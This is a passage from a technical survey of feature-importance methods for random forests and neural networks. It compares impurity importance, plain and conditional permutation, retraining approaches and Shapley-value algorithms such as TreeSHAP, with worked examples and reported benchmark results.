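Recalculating the reductions in impurity on the new cases isn't enough, because they still can't be negative and chance differences would continue to add up. Li and colleagues tested both versions on simulated data with 1,000 cases and 50 inputs. The five relevant inputs were among the ten with the fewest possible values, which made the task especially hard for impurity importance. Li and colleagues also used genomic data with 80 inputs and simulated answers. The table shows how often a relevant input scored higher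 than an irrelevant one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method, for predicting a class | Simulated data, leaves of 1 case or more | Simulated data, leaves of 100 or more | Genomic data, leaves of 1 or more | Genomic data, leaves of 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impurity importance | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Impurity recalculated on out-of-bag cases | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
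| Li and colleagues' out-of-bag score | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Conditional inference forest | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

With the deepest trees, ordinary impurity importance ranked the simulated inputs far worse than chance. Larger leaves removed much of the bias, but the out-of-bag score did even better and hardly depended on leaf size in the simulated data. A similar score by Zhou and Hooker performed about as well. These tests don't show how well either score works with correlated inputs, because Li and colleagues shuffled the irrelevant genomic inputs to remove their correlations with the relevant ones.

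In *The revival of the Gini importance?*, Nembrini, König and Wright (2018) offer a correction that is almost as fast to compute as the standard score. Their correction develops an earlier idea of adding artificial, uninformative inputs to the data and using their scores to estimate the bias. They report that it removes the bias due to the number of categories. But in Li and colleagues' simulated classification test with deep trees, it scored only 0.56.

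Li and Melikechi's simpler remedy is to add a tiny random number, between −0.0001 and 0.0001, to every value of every categorical input before growing the forest. The categories stay separate, but no two cases now have the same value, so a categorical input has as many possible split points as a continuous one. They tested this on 200 cases with 25 continuous and 25 binary inputs, where five of each kind were relevant. With independent inputs and linear effects, the chance that a relevant input outscored an irrelevant one rose from 0.80 to 0.94, or to 0.96 with fresh noise for each tree. A conditional inference forest and Zhou and Hooker's score both reached 0.92. When each continuous input was correlated with a binary one, the noise raised that chance from 0.71 to 0.86. On 51 real datasets, the noise barely changed the forest's prediction error.

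But adding noise doesn't stop the trees from fitting noise in the answers. In the model with X and Z, the total is still 3 and each input now gets half, so each scores 1.5 instead of its true contribution of 1. The ranking improves because the excess is spread more evenly across the inputs, but irrelevant inputs still have positive scores.

Oh (2026), in *Truncated Out-of-Bag Probability Gain*, uses out-of-bag cases to choose inputs one at a time. To score a candidate, Oh trains a small new forest on that input and those already chosen, then uses it to predict the probability of the correct class for every out-of-bag case. The score is the average increase in this probability, counting any decrease as zero. On 26 datasets, the method had the best average rank for accuracy among 15 selection methods, and it matched the accuracy of the strongest competitor with 21 times less computation. The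 selected inputs also varied less between samples than with criteria that counted decreases.

Ignoring decreases gives every candidate some credit for noise, as impurity importance does. Oh argues that this credit is similar for all candidates and so largely cancels out in the ranking. That may not hold when some candidates are binary and others continuous, since trees have more opportunities to fit noise with a continuous input. The method also grows new forests at every step, so it identifies which inputs are useful for prediction but doesn't measure how much an existing forest relies on each.

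### When impurity importance has a definite meaning

Scornet studied what impurity importance estimates as the number of cases grows. When the inputs are independent, their effects add up, and the trees stop growing while their cells still contain many cases, each input's score approaches the variance of its own effect. For the linear model Y = 3·x1 + x2 + noise, with both inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the scores approach 9/12 and 1/12. Permutation importance estimates twice these variances.

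Many forests don't meet the condition on tree size, including those grown with the usual R package's default settings. Scornet warns against using scores from fully grown trees because those scores include the noise.

If the inputs interact, the score also depends on the order of the splits. Scornet's example is a product of the inputs, such as 4·x1·x2. The two inputs are interchangeable, so the tree can split on either first. The input split first gets 0.25 from that split, and the other gets 0.31 from the next level. Minimal depth would rank them in the opposite order. A forest can even out such differences by averaging over many trees.

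The example network contains an interaction too, because x1 affects the output only when x2 is more than three times as large as x1. Suppose the cases are spread evenly over the square and there is no noise. If a tree made all its splits on x2 first and then split on x1, x1 would get 7% of the total score. In the reverse order, it would get 4%. Mean squared slope also ranked x2 first, but it gave x1 30% of the total. The slope for x1 is a steep 3, but it covers such a small area that x1 adds little to the variance of the output.

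Correlated inputs can cause much larger differences between trees. Scornet analysed a model in which x1 and x2 have equal, additive effects. With a correlation of 0.75, a tree that splits on x1 first can give x1 93% of their joint score, while one that splits on x2 first can give x1 only 7%. The joint score is well defined even though its division between the two inputs is not. Averaging over many trees can bring the shares closer to 50% each, but the shares could also be nearly equal when only one input affects the answer and trees often split on the other instead. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) tries to address this while the forest is growing. Before choosing a split, it reweights the cases in each cell to reduce the correlation between a candidate input and the others.

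## Shuffling or varying an input

Protocols that need only a model's predictions work the same way on a shallow network, a deep network and a random forest. We change one input, run the model again and record how the prediction changes. Choosing the new values is the hard part, because many combinations of inputs never occur in real data.

### Profiles and noise

Lek and colleagues developed the profile method for ecological networks in the 1990s. It draws curves that show how the output changes as one input varies:

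1. Divide the input's range into equal intervals.
2. Hold every other input at its minimum, and calculate the output at each point along the range.
3. Repeat with the other inputs at their first quartiles, medians, third quartiles and maximums, which gives five curves for each input.

Lek and colleagues used 12 points per curve. *Cascaded neural networks improving fish species prediction accuracy* (Franceschini, Gandola and colleagues, 2018) used 50 intervals for small networks that predicted whether a fish species lived at a river site. Ding and colleagues used 101 points for their dye network.

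In the example network, with x2 at 1, the curve for x1 climbs from 1 to 2 as x1 goes from 0 to 1/3, then stays flat. With x2 at 0.5, it climbs from 0.5 to 1 as x1 goes from 0 to 1/6, then stays flat. With x2 at 0, it is flat throughout. The effect of x1 therefore depends on x2, an interaction that a single score would not show. A forest's curves would look similar, but with steps. *Optimizing sonication-assisted hydrodistillation of Cinnamomum tamala essential oil using response surface methodology* still uses the method to find good settings for extracting oil from leaves.

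But the combination of values set for the other inputs can be impossible. Three inputs in the river data are the percentages of a site's area covered by runs, pools and riffles (types of water flow). Their maximums are 100, 90 and 100, so the top curve for any other input, which sets all three to their maximums, describes a site with 290% of its area covered.

The noise perturbation method takes real cases, adds random noise to one input while leaving the others unchanged, and measures the change in the output or the rise in error. *The role of artificial intelligence in developing a banking risk index* notes that the user must choose the measure of change and the range of the noise. Franceschini and colleagues added noise between −0.3 and 0.3 to inputs scaled from 0 to 1, while *The artificial neural network approach based on uniform design* used 30 random changes of up to one standard deviation.

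The range over which inputs are varied can affect their ranking. In the example network, very small noise changes the output in proportion to the slope, so x1 accounts for 30% of the total mean squared change, the same as its share of the mean squared slopes. If we instead replace each value with a random one from the data, x1's share falls to 7%.

Large noise also produces impossible cases. In *An ecologically constrained procedure for sensitivity analysis of Artificial Neural Networks*, Franceschini, Tancioni and colleagues (2019) used a network with 27 inputs and eight hidden units to predict the number of fish species at 368 Italian river sites. They first added noise of up to ±0.5 to each scaled input. The median scaled slope of the riverbed was about 0.09, so at a typical site about 40% of the noisy values would be negative, meaning that the river ran uphill.

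They then restricted the changes. For each site, they found the sites most similar to it on the other 26 inputs, and varied the remaining input only within the range found at those sites. The rise in error fell sharply for the inputs most closely tied to a site's position along the river:

| Input | Rise in error, unrestricted noise | Rise in error, restricted changes |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 101.1% | 17.1% |
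| pH | 57.8% | 9.3% |
| Distance from source | 52.7% | 14.5% |
| Sampled area | 38.5% | 10.1% |

Conductivity, the area of pools and human disturbance moved up the ranking, and pH dropped to eighth. Franceschini and colleagues couldn't check the new ranking because nobody knows the true one. A network trained on only the six inputs that scored above 10% explained 44% of the variance at the test sites, compared with 67.5% for the full network. Comparing it with a network trained on the top six inputs from the unrestricted ranking would have been more informative.

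### Partial dependence

A partial dependence curve keeps the real values of the other inputs. To find its height at a value v, we set input j to v in every case and average the predictions:

PD_j(v) = (1/N) · Σ_i f(x_i with input j set to v)

For the example network with independent, evenly spread inputs, the curve for x2 is 2·x2 − x2²/6, which rises from 0 to 1.83. The curve for x1 rises from 0.5 to 1 as x1 goes from 0 to 1/3, then stays flat. Averaging hides the interaction between the inputs. Raising x1 from 0 increases the output by up to 0.9 when x2 is 0.9, but by at most 0.1 when x2 is 0.1. An individual conditional expectation plot shows these differences by drawing a separate curve for each case.

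### Permutation importance

Breiman introduced permutation importance, the rise in error when one input is shuffled, for random forests in 2001. If L measures the error of a prediction, the score of input j is

PI_j = (1/N) · Σ_i [L(y_i, f(x_i with input j shuffled)) − L(y_i, f(x_i))]

Breiman tested each tree on its out-of-bag cases. For other models, we can use the training data or new data. *Model Transparency and Interpretability* (2022) recommends using training data to measure how much the model relies on an input, and new data to measure how much the input helps the model predict.

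Suppose the example network predicts perfectly and its inputs are independent and evenly spread. The error before shuffling is zero, so the score is the mean squared change in the output. The old and new values of x1 are independent draws, so for a fixed x2 the mean squared change is twice the variance that x1 produces. That variance is x2³/9 − x2⁴/36, and its average over x2 is 1/45. So x1 scores 2/45, or 0.044. The same calculation for x2 gives 26/45, or 0.578.

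The calculation uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works the same way at any depth. Chang, Rampasek and Goldenberg (2017), in *Dropout Feature Ranking for Deep Learning Models*, simulated 10,000 cases with 40 independent inputs, 20 of which affected the answer, always as products of two inputs. Shuffling the inputs of a network with two hidden layers gave a ranking whose correlation with the true order of these 20 inputs was 0.988, compared with 0.983 for a random forest's impurity importance. For the five most important inputs, the rank correlations were 0.949 for shuffling and 0.885 for the forest.

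### Ten inputs with known coefficients

Correlated inputs are a harder test. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, simulated answers from a linear formula:

y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0·x6 + 0.5·x7 + 0.8·x8 + 1.2·x9 + 1.5·x10 + noise

Each input was evenly spread between 0 and 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. Hooker and Mentch controlled the correlation between x1 and x2 and kept all the other inputs independent. They trained a linear model, a random forest and a network with one hidden layer of 20 units on 2,000 cases, scored the inputs by permutation, and averaged the rankings over repeated simulations.

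The correct importances are known here because, for a linear model and squared error, an input's permutation importance is twice its squared coefficient times its variance. The first five inputs should therefore tie, below x9 and x10.

With independent inputs, all three models produced this ranking. With a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the network both ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, and often above x9, which has a larger coefficient. The linear model's ranking did not change. The forest's out-of-bag scores had the same fault, so testing on cases that a tree hasn't seen doesn't prevent it.

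Hooker and Mentch then lowered the coefficients of x1 and x2 to 0.8 and tried six sample sizes between 100 and 5,000. In small samples, even a weak correlation made x1 and x2 look more important than x3, x4 and x5. With more data, the error disappeared for weak correlations, but for strong ones it only shrank and was still present with 5,000 cases.

### How each model extrapolates

This happens because shuffling an input breaks its correlation with the other inputs. If x1 and x2 are nearly equal in the training data, shuffling x2 creates cases with a low x1 and a high x2, for which the model had no training data. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that includes sex and pregnancy, where shuffling would create records of pregnant men.

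In the example network, suppose x1 equals x2 in every real case. Then 3x1 is never less than x2, so the output is always 2·x2, and x1 could change slightly in almost any case without affecting the output. Shuffling x1 moves one case in six into the triangle, where x1 does matter, and these cases, which could not occur, account for x1's entire score of 1/36.

A trained model's behaviour in such places depends on its type. Suppose the answer is x1 plus a little noise, and x2 is irrelevant but almost equal to x1. A tree can then separate low answers from high ones almost as well by cutting the data at x2 = 0.5 as at x1 = 0.5, so a forest will contain both kinds of tree. In each tree, the answers in the two cells average about 0.25 and 0.75.

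| Case | Tree that cuts x1 | Tree that cuts x2 | Average | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: (0.2, 0.2) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| x2 shuffled: (0.2, 0.9) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Shuffling x2 doubles the prediction, although x2 has no effect on the answer. Real trees have many more cuts, but a cell that covers an empty corner must still get its average from training cases elsewhere. Hooker and Mentch grew 100 forests on data of this kind, with a correlation of 0.9. The predictions depended almost entirely on x1 among the training cases, but on both inputs in the empty corners.

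This doesn't fully explain the experiment with ten inputs, where x1 and x2 had real and equal effects. If the correct output is x1 + x2, the two trees predict about 0.5 and 1.5 at (0.2, 0.9), and their average of 1.0 is close to the correct 1.1. Hooker and Mentch suggest a further cause. A forest normally understates an input's effect near the ends of that input's range, because it averages over whole cells. Two correlated inputs have a strong joint effect, so the trees split on them more often and understate their effects less than those of x3, x4 and x5.

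Networks go wrong in a different way. Across 100 networks trained on the data with one relevant input, Hooker and Mentch found that predictions varied much more in the empty corners than near the training cases. Because the errors are squared, fluctuations in either direction add to the measured importance.

A better-fitted network may avoid the problem. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the test with ten inputs. Their network explained about 99% of the variance in new data, and its scores for x1 and x2 stayed close to those for independent inputs. Their random forest explained 85% and still scored both inputs too high.

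The linear model did well because the true relationship was linear, so its predictions stayed correct in the empty corners. Borgonovo and colleagues also fitted Boston house prices with a regression that included products of pairs of inputs. This regression was the most accurate of their three models on test data, but shuffling the zoning variable gave a score of about 220, while the variance of the prices was 84. After they restricted the shuffling to realistic values, the score fell to 0.72. In a network with two hidden layers of seven units, the score for highway access was about four times as high without the restriction. The forest's scores changed much less, since a forest can't predict a value outside the range of its training answers.

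Partial dependence curves have the same weakness, because they set an input to the same value in every case. When x1 equals x2 in all the data, the curve for x1 in the example network still rises from 0.5 to 1. Accumulated local effects, an alternative by Apley and Zhu, would give a flat line for x1. It moves the input across one narrow interval at a time, using only the cases already in that interval, and adds up the average changes.

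### Shuffling within realistic limits

Conditional permutation replaces an input with a value that is plausible given the other inputs. In 2008, Strobl and colleagues proposed a version for random forests that uses the trees' cut points to divide the cases into groups, then shuffles the input within each group. This version can't be applied to a neural network because a network has no cut points.

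Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, use a procedure that works with any model:

1. Train a small forest to predict input j from the other inputs.
2. Subtract its prediction from the actual value in each case. The remainder is the part of the input that the others can't account for.
3. Shuffle the remainders among the cases and add them back to the predictions.
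4. Run the original model, such as a deep network, on the new values and record the rise in error.

They also proved, for linear models, that plain permutation can give an irrelevant input a score that doesn't approach zero however many test cases we use. Training on a limited sample gives the irrelevant input a small weight, and errors in the weights of correlated inputs partly compensate for it. Shuffling removes this compensation. More training data would reduce the problem.

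Step 3 can still produce impossible values, because a remainder from one part of the data may not fit another. Borgonovo and colleagues convert each input to a normal distribution, shuffle the remainders on that scale and convert back, so the new values stay within the input's observed range. They prove that the new cases follow the same distribution as the data if the inputs are linked as they would be in a multivariate normal distribution (a Gaussian copula), though real inputs may not be.

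The user can also choose which correlations to preserve. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes an R package, treats plain and conditional permutation as two extremes. Plain permutation preserves none of an input's correlations with other inputs, conditional permutation preserves all of them, and "relative" importance preserves those with a chosen set of inputs.

Unlike a plain score, a conditional score measures what an input adds to the information in the other inputs. In the test with ten inputs, a correlation of 0.9 lowers the correct conditional score of x1 from 0.167 to 0.033, because x2 already supplies most of the information in x1. As a result, x1 ranks below x7, which scores 0.044 even though its coefficient is half as large. Reading the conditional ranking as a list of the largest effects would therefore be misleading.

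### Retraining without the input

The classical stepwise method, which retrains the model without the input, also avoids impossible cases. Hooker and Mentch prefer to shuffle the input before retraining, so that the new model has as many inputs as the old one. In their simulations, retraining and conditional permutation ranked the inputs alike for all three kinds of model.

They also compared the variant with ordinary out-of-bag permutation in a forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 inputs. Temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation but low after retraining, probably because the data also include a "feels-like" temperature. An analyst choosing inputs from the first ranking might have kept temperature and dropped the year, even though the year was more useful.

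Retraining requires a new model for each input. This is easy for a network with eight inputs but can be impractical for a large network with hundreds. One shortcut is to keep the original network and hold the input at its mean, as in one of the improved stepwise methods. *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks* (Gao, Stevens and colleagues, 2022) shows that the result can be far from that of retraining. For a linear model with standardised inputs, if x1 has a coefficient of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.9 with another input, holding it at its mean gives a score of 2.25, while retraining gives 0.43.

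Gao and colleagues approximate the retrained network instead:

1. Hold the input at its mean in all the training cases, and calculate the original network's errors.
2. For each case, calculate how a small change in each connection weight would alter the output.
3. Use a regression to find the combination of small weight changes that best removes the errors, with a penalty on large changes.
4. Apply these changes and measure the error of the adjusted network.

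In a test with four inputs, the approximation took 0.6 seconds and full retraining took 7.5, with similar accuracy. Another test used ten measures of ocean temperature, several of them almost identical, to predict winter rain in the southwestern United States. Holding an input at its mean greatly overstated the importance of two of the measures compared with retraining, while the approximation came much closer to the retraining results. The proof for the approximation requires a very wide network, in which small weight changes have nearly linear effects.

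In *Reliable and Scalable Variable Importance Estimation via Warm-Start and Early Stopping*, Sun and Raskutti (2024) replace the regression with ordinary training. They start from the original weights, hold the input at its mean and continue training until the error on separate validation cases stops improving. With 100 inputs and 5,000 cases, this was about as precise as Gao and colleagues' method. It was also much faster, because the regression needs repeated trials to choose its penalty.

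Sun and Raskutti's method also works for gradient boosting. It has no direct equivalent for a random forest because the trees grow separately, so we would have to grow a new forest without the input. For networks, the method's confidence intervals contained an input's true importance close to the intended 95% of the time when the input mattered, but far less often when its true importance was zero. The intervals are therefore unreliable for deciding whether an input matters at all.

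The table compares the protocols on the example network when x1 equals x2 in every case:

| Protocol | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Extra models for p inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain permutation | 0.028 | 0.546 | None |
| Holding the input at its mean | 0 | 0.273 | None |
| Conditional permutation | 0 | 0 | p small ones, to predict each input from the others |
| Leaving the input out and retraining | 0 | 0 | p full ones |

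The last two protocols give both inputs a score of zero because either one can replace the other. We would have to remove both to find out that the predictions depend on them. Hooker and Mentch recommend testing pairs jointly for this reason, but with 100 inputs there are 4,950 pairs to test.

### The case for plain permutation

Some researchers defend plain permutation as a description of the trained model, not of the world. *Boosted decision trees* (2022) says the score measures an input's importance "for this particular training", not its intrinsic merit. Gao and colleagues similarly consider holding an input at its mean suitable for measuring how much that input affects a model, but not how much it affects the answer.

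Borgonovo and colleagues' results imply that, for a model that predicts perfectly, an input's plain permutation score is zero only if the model ignores that input. Conditional permutation lacks this property. A regulator checking whether a lending model uses an applicant's postcode could get a score of zero from conditional permutation even if the model does use it, because other inputs may reveal the same information.

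This defence works for testing whether a model uses an input at all. It is weaker for ranking inputs, because the size of a score still depends on predictions for impossible cases. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) gives a guarantee for plain permutation that assumes the shuffled cases could occur in the real data, but its guarantee for conditional permutation doesn't need this assumption.

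Plain permutation can also understate the importance of correlated inputs. *Boosted decision trees* and *Learning Topological Features of $\widehat Z$-invariants* (2026) both warn that when we shuffle one input, the model can get the same information from another input correlated with it. But *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) points out that an input's score doesn't necessarily shrink as its correlation with another input approaches 1.

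When two inputs are identical, their separate scores depend on how the model divides its reliance between them. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal and evenly spread between 0 and 1, so the models x1 + x2 and 2·x1 make the same predictions. Shuffling one input at a time gives each input a score of 1/6 in the first model, but gives x1 a score of 2/3 and x2 a score of 0 in the second. Shuffling the inputs together, so that they stay equal, gives 2/3 for both models. Sharing the reliance equally halves the total of the separate scores because the error is squared.

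Shuffling whole groups is also more practical for deep networks with thousands of related inputs, such as pixels. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies it to networks that first predict named concepts and then use them to choose a class. The networks also have a side channel for other information, which they could use to bypass the concepts. On a dataset of bird photographs, shuffling all the concepts lowered accuracy by 72 percentage points, while shuffling the side channel lowered it by one point. Plain permutation is a reasonable choice here because the aim is only to find out what the network uses.

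*Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches* (2025) shuffles features of brain recordings across trials. It cautions that a feature with no influence on the network may still contain information about what the person saw or heard. Graph neural networks work on cases that are linked to each other. *Adaptive Node Feature Selection For Graph Neural Networks* (2025) supports permutation tests for these networks, but warns that when linked cases tend to have the same answer, any feature can look important if it varies enough.

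## Shapley values in networks and forests

Shuffling one input measures its effect while all the others keep their real values. If two inputs carry the same information, or affect the prediction only in combination, that effect depends on which other inputs the model has. The Shapley value averages an input's effect over every possible set of the other inputs. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among the players, and Lundberg and Lee popularised it in 2017 for explaining predictions, under the name SHAP.

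### The formula

For a case with n inputs, let v(S) be the model's output when it knows only the values of the inputs in the set S. The Shapley value of input i is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S and i) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the inputs in S come before i when we reveal the inputs in a random order. The Shapley value of i is therefore the average change in the output when we reveal i.

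The model still needs values for the missing inputs, and the simplest choice is to take them from a baseline. For the example network at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), we need four outputs: f(0, 0) = 0, f(1, 0) = 0, f(0, 1) = 1 and f(1, 1) = 2. There are two possible orders:

| Order | Change when x1 is revealed | Change when x2 is revealed |
|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | 0 | 2 |
| x2, then x1 | 1 | 1 |
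| Average (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Integrated gradients gave 0 for x1 and 2 for x2 with the same case and baseline. Shapley values give x1 some credit because revealing x2 first moves the input to (0, 1), a corner of the triangle where x1 affects the output.

Alone, x1 adds nothing to the output and x2 adds 1. The remaining 1 appears only when the network has both inputs, and the formula divides it equally between them. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, object that this merges separate and joint effects. A score of 0.5 for x1 could also come from an input that always adds 0.5 by itself, so they recommend reporting the two kinds of effect separately.

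To rank inputs globally, users commonly average the absolute scores over many cases. With baseline (0, 0) and cases spread evenly over the square, the averages are 0.22 for x1 and 0.72 for x2.

Shapley proved that only this formula has all four of the following properties. The scores add up to the whole change in the output, interchangeable inputs get equal scores, an input that never changes the output gets zero, and an input's score for the sum of two functions is the sum of its scores for each function. These properties determine how to divide the credit once we have chosen v, but not how to choose v.

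### What a missing input means

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* distinguishes three common choices. We can take the missing values from one baseline, as above. We can take them from other cases in the data and average the outputs, which gives marginal (or "interventional") Shapley values. Or we can average only over values that are plausible given the inputs we know, which gives conditional Shapley values. The marginal and conditional values agree if the inputs are independent, but otherwise they can be very different, as these scores for the example network at (1, 1) show:

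| Source of the missing values | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Baseline (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal, independent inputs | 0.11 | 0.94 |
| Marginal, x1 always equal to x2 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Conditional, x1 always equal to x2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the last two rows, x1 has no effect on the output for any real case. Its marginal score of 0.08 comes entirely from impossible combinations, as its permutation importance did. Conditional values avoid such combinations, but they give x1 half the credit because knowing x1 tells us x2. They could even give credit to an input the model doesn't use.

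The choice between marginal and conditional values therefore depends on the purpose of the explanation. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, describe marginal values as true to the model and conditional values as true to the data. They worked at the lender Discover, and American law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. Marginal values seem better for this purpose, since the reasons given should be features the model used.

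### Counting the subsets

A model with n inputs has 2^n sets of known inputs. A network with eight inputs, typical of the older ecological models, has only 256. Even if we fill in the missing values from 100 background cases, we need just 25,600 runs of the network, which takes almost no time. The number grows quickly with more inputs:

| Inputs | Subsets | Time at a million subsets per second |
|---|---|---|
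| 10 | 1,024 | 0.001 seconds |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 18 minutes |
| 100 | 1.27 × 10^30 | 40 quadrillion years |

Extra layers make each run slower but don't change the number of subsets. Exact calculation was feasible for the older networks because they had few inputs, and it is equally feasible for a deep network with ten inputs.

### Estimates for any model

With more inputs, we can sample the orders instead of going through all of them:

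1. Start from the baseline and put the inputs in a random order.
2. Reveal them one at a time, and record how much each one changes the output.
3. Repeat with new random orders, and average the changes for each input.

With 100 inputs, 1,000 orders take 101,000 runs of the model. Halving the typical error requires four times as many.

KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper, uses regression instead. It approximates v(S) by a constant plus one coefficient for each known input, and gives each subset the weight

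(n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is infinite when S is empty or complete, so the regression must match those two outputs exactly. In the example network, that fixes the constant at 0 and makes the coefficients add up to 2. The other two subsets have equal weights, so we minimise

(φ1 − 0)² + (φ2 − 1)²

subject to φ1 + φ2 = 2. The solution is again 0.5 and 1.5.

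The regression gives exact Shapley values if it includes every subset, and an estimate if it uses a sample. The weights favour very small and very large subsets, where a single input's effect is "most visible" (*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, 2026). With 100 inputs, the single-input subsets have about 25 times the total weight of the 50-input subsets, although there are vastly more 50-input subsets.

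### DeepSHAP and the second hidden layer

DeepSHAP estimates Shapley values for a network by comparing the case with several baselines. For each baseline, it divides the change in each unit's output among the signals entering that unit, usually in proportion to how much each signal changed the unit's weighted sum. It combines these shares layer by layer, from the output back to the inputs, and then averages the results over the baselines.

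For the example network with baseline (0, 0), DeepSHAP gives 0 for x1 and 2 for x2, but the correct scores are 0.5 and 1.5. The error comes from the second hidden unit, relu(3x1 − x2). DeepSHAP divides the change of 2 in this unit's output into 3 for x1 and −1 for x2. The unit's exact Shapley values are 2.5 and −0.5, because revealing x2 before x1 leaves the unit off and its output unchanged. Subtracting these exact values from the first unit's 3 and 1 gives the correct scores.

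This unit-by-unit correction is exact for any shallow network with a linear output, since the Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values. The correction saves time only if each hidden unit has few inputs. In a deep network, a later unit applies its nonlinear function to signals that each depend on many inputs. We can't reveal those signals one at a time by revealing inputs, so combining scores layer by layer is only an approximation.

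### TreeSHAP step by step

According to *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026), exact calculation is generally feasible only when an algorithm can exploit the model's structure. Decision trees have such structure, because each leaf depends only on the inputs along one path. A forest's Shapley values are the averages of its trees' values.

The original TreeSHAP algorithm doesn't need background cases. When it reaches a split on a missing input, it follows both branches and weights them by the fraction of training cases that took each one. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, describe the calculation leaf by leaf:

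1. Multiply the leaf's value by the fraction of training cases that took each branch on the path to it. This is the leaf's contribution to the output when all the inputs are missing.
2. For each input on the path, check whether the case satisfies all the path's splits on that input. If it does, knowing the input divides the contribution by the fractions for those splits. If it doesn't, knowing the input reduces the contribution to zero.
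3. Group the sets of known inputs by size. Sets of the same size have the same weight in the Shapley formula, so the algorithm can work with totals for each size instead of listing every set.
4. Calculate each input's Shapley value for this leaf.
5. Add up the values over all the leaves, and average over the trees.

We can apply this to the tree from the earlier sections, which outputs 0 when x2 is below 0.5 and otherwise outputs 1 if x1 is below 0.2 and 2 if not. Suppose the training cases are spread evenly over the square. For the leaf with value 2, the contribution with no known inputs is 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. At (1, 1), knowing x2 doubles it and knowing x1 multiplies it by 1.25, which gives the values in the first row:

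| Leaf | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Value 1 | −0.15 | 0.05 |
| Value 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.15 | 0.95 |

The total of 1.1 is the difference between the output of 2 and the tree's average output of 0.9.

TreeSHAP's running time is proportional to

cases × trees × leaves per tree × depth²

For 500 trees with 100 leaves each and a depth of 10, that is about five million steps per case. The number of inputs doesn't appear in the formula, so the algorithm can handle a forest with 100 inputs.

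### Two trees with the same function

Following both branches is fast, but the resulting scores depend on how the tree is built. Liu and colleagues give an example with 2,500 cases and two correlated inputs:

| | x2 low | x2 high |
|---|---|---|
| x1 low | 500 cases, output 10 | 250 cases, output −5 |
| x1 high | 250 cases, output −5 | 1,500 cases, output 10 |

We can build a tree with these outputs by splitting on either input first. Suppose we explain a case with both inputs low, and consider the set where we know x1 but not x2. If the tree splits on x1 first, we follow the low branch and weight its two x2 branches by their 500 and 250 cases, which gives an average output of 5. If the tree splits on x2 first, we weight the x2 branches by all the cases, 750 low and 1,750 high, and then follow the low x1 branch under each. This gives an average of −0.5.

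As a result, x1 scores 4.25 in one tree and −1.25 in the other, although the trees make identical predictions. Its marginal value is 1.5 in both. Interventional TreeSHAP, a later variant of the algorithm, doesn't have this problem because it calculates marginal values by comparing the case with background cases.

Training does not always clearly favour one of two such trees. Filom and colleagues give an example in which both trees compute the same function and their first splits reduce impurity almost equally, so training could produce either. For at least 27% of the data, the two trees' path-dependent scores (those from the original algorithm) rank different inputs first.

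Liu and colleagues' example uses single trees, but it extends to forests. A forest made entirely of one kind of tree would compute the same function as a forest made entirely of the other, but their scores would differ. Real forests contain a mixture, and averaging may reduce the difference. In the example, an equal mixture gives x1 the marginal value of 1.5, but only because the two inputs are interchangeable there.

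The errors are large enough to matter in practice. Liu and colleagues trained boosted trees on 96 real datasets and measured the size of the separate and joint effects, using the same branch weights as path-dependent TreeSHAP. In 33 datasets, the results differed by more than 30% from those based on the full background data. With the correct method and only 100 background cases, the results differed by that much in nine datasets. In simulations with correlated inputs, more data did not remove the error of path-dependent TreeSHAP.

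Marginal values used to take much longer to compute than path-dependent ones. On a small model with 20 trees of depth 5, with 8,000 cases to explain and 8,000 background cases, interventional TreeSHAP took 295 seconds and path-dependent TreeSHAP took 0.09 seconds. Liu and colleagues' algorithm, FastPD, took 1.3 seconds. But its worst-case running time grows exponentially with tree depth, so it suits shallow boosted trees better than the deep trees of a typical random forest.

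### Deeper trees

Path-dependent TreeSHAP is also slow on deep trees, because its running time grows with the square of the depth. Wettenstein and colleagues avoid this by calculating the Shapley value differently. They include each of the other inputs with probability p, calculate the expected effect of adding input i, and average this effect over all values of p from 0 to 1.

In the example network with baseline (0, 0), adding x1 at the input (1, 1) changes the output by 1 if x2 is set to 1 and by 0 if x2 is at its baseline of 0. The expected effect is therefore p, and its average over p is 0.5, as before.

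For a tree, the expected effect is a polynomial in p. Gauss-Legendre quadrature, a standard numerical method, can average it exactly from its values at a few points. Eight points are enough for paths with up to 16 different inputs. For longer paths the result is approximate, but in the reported tests eight points still gave results accurate to the limit of the computer's usual precision.

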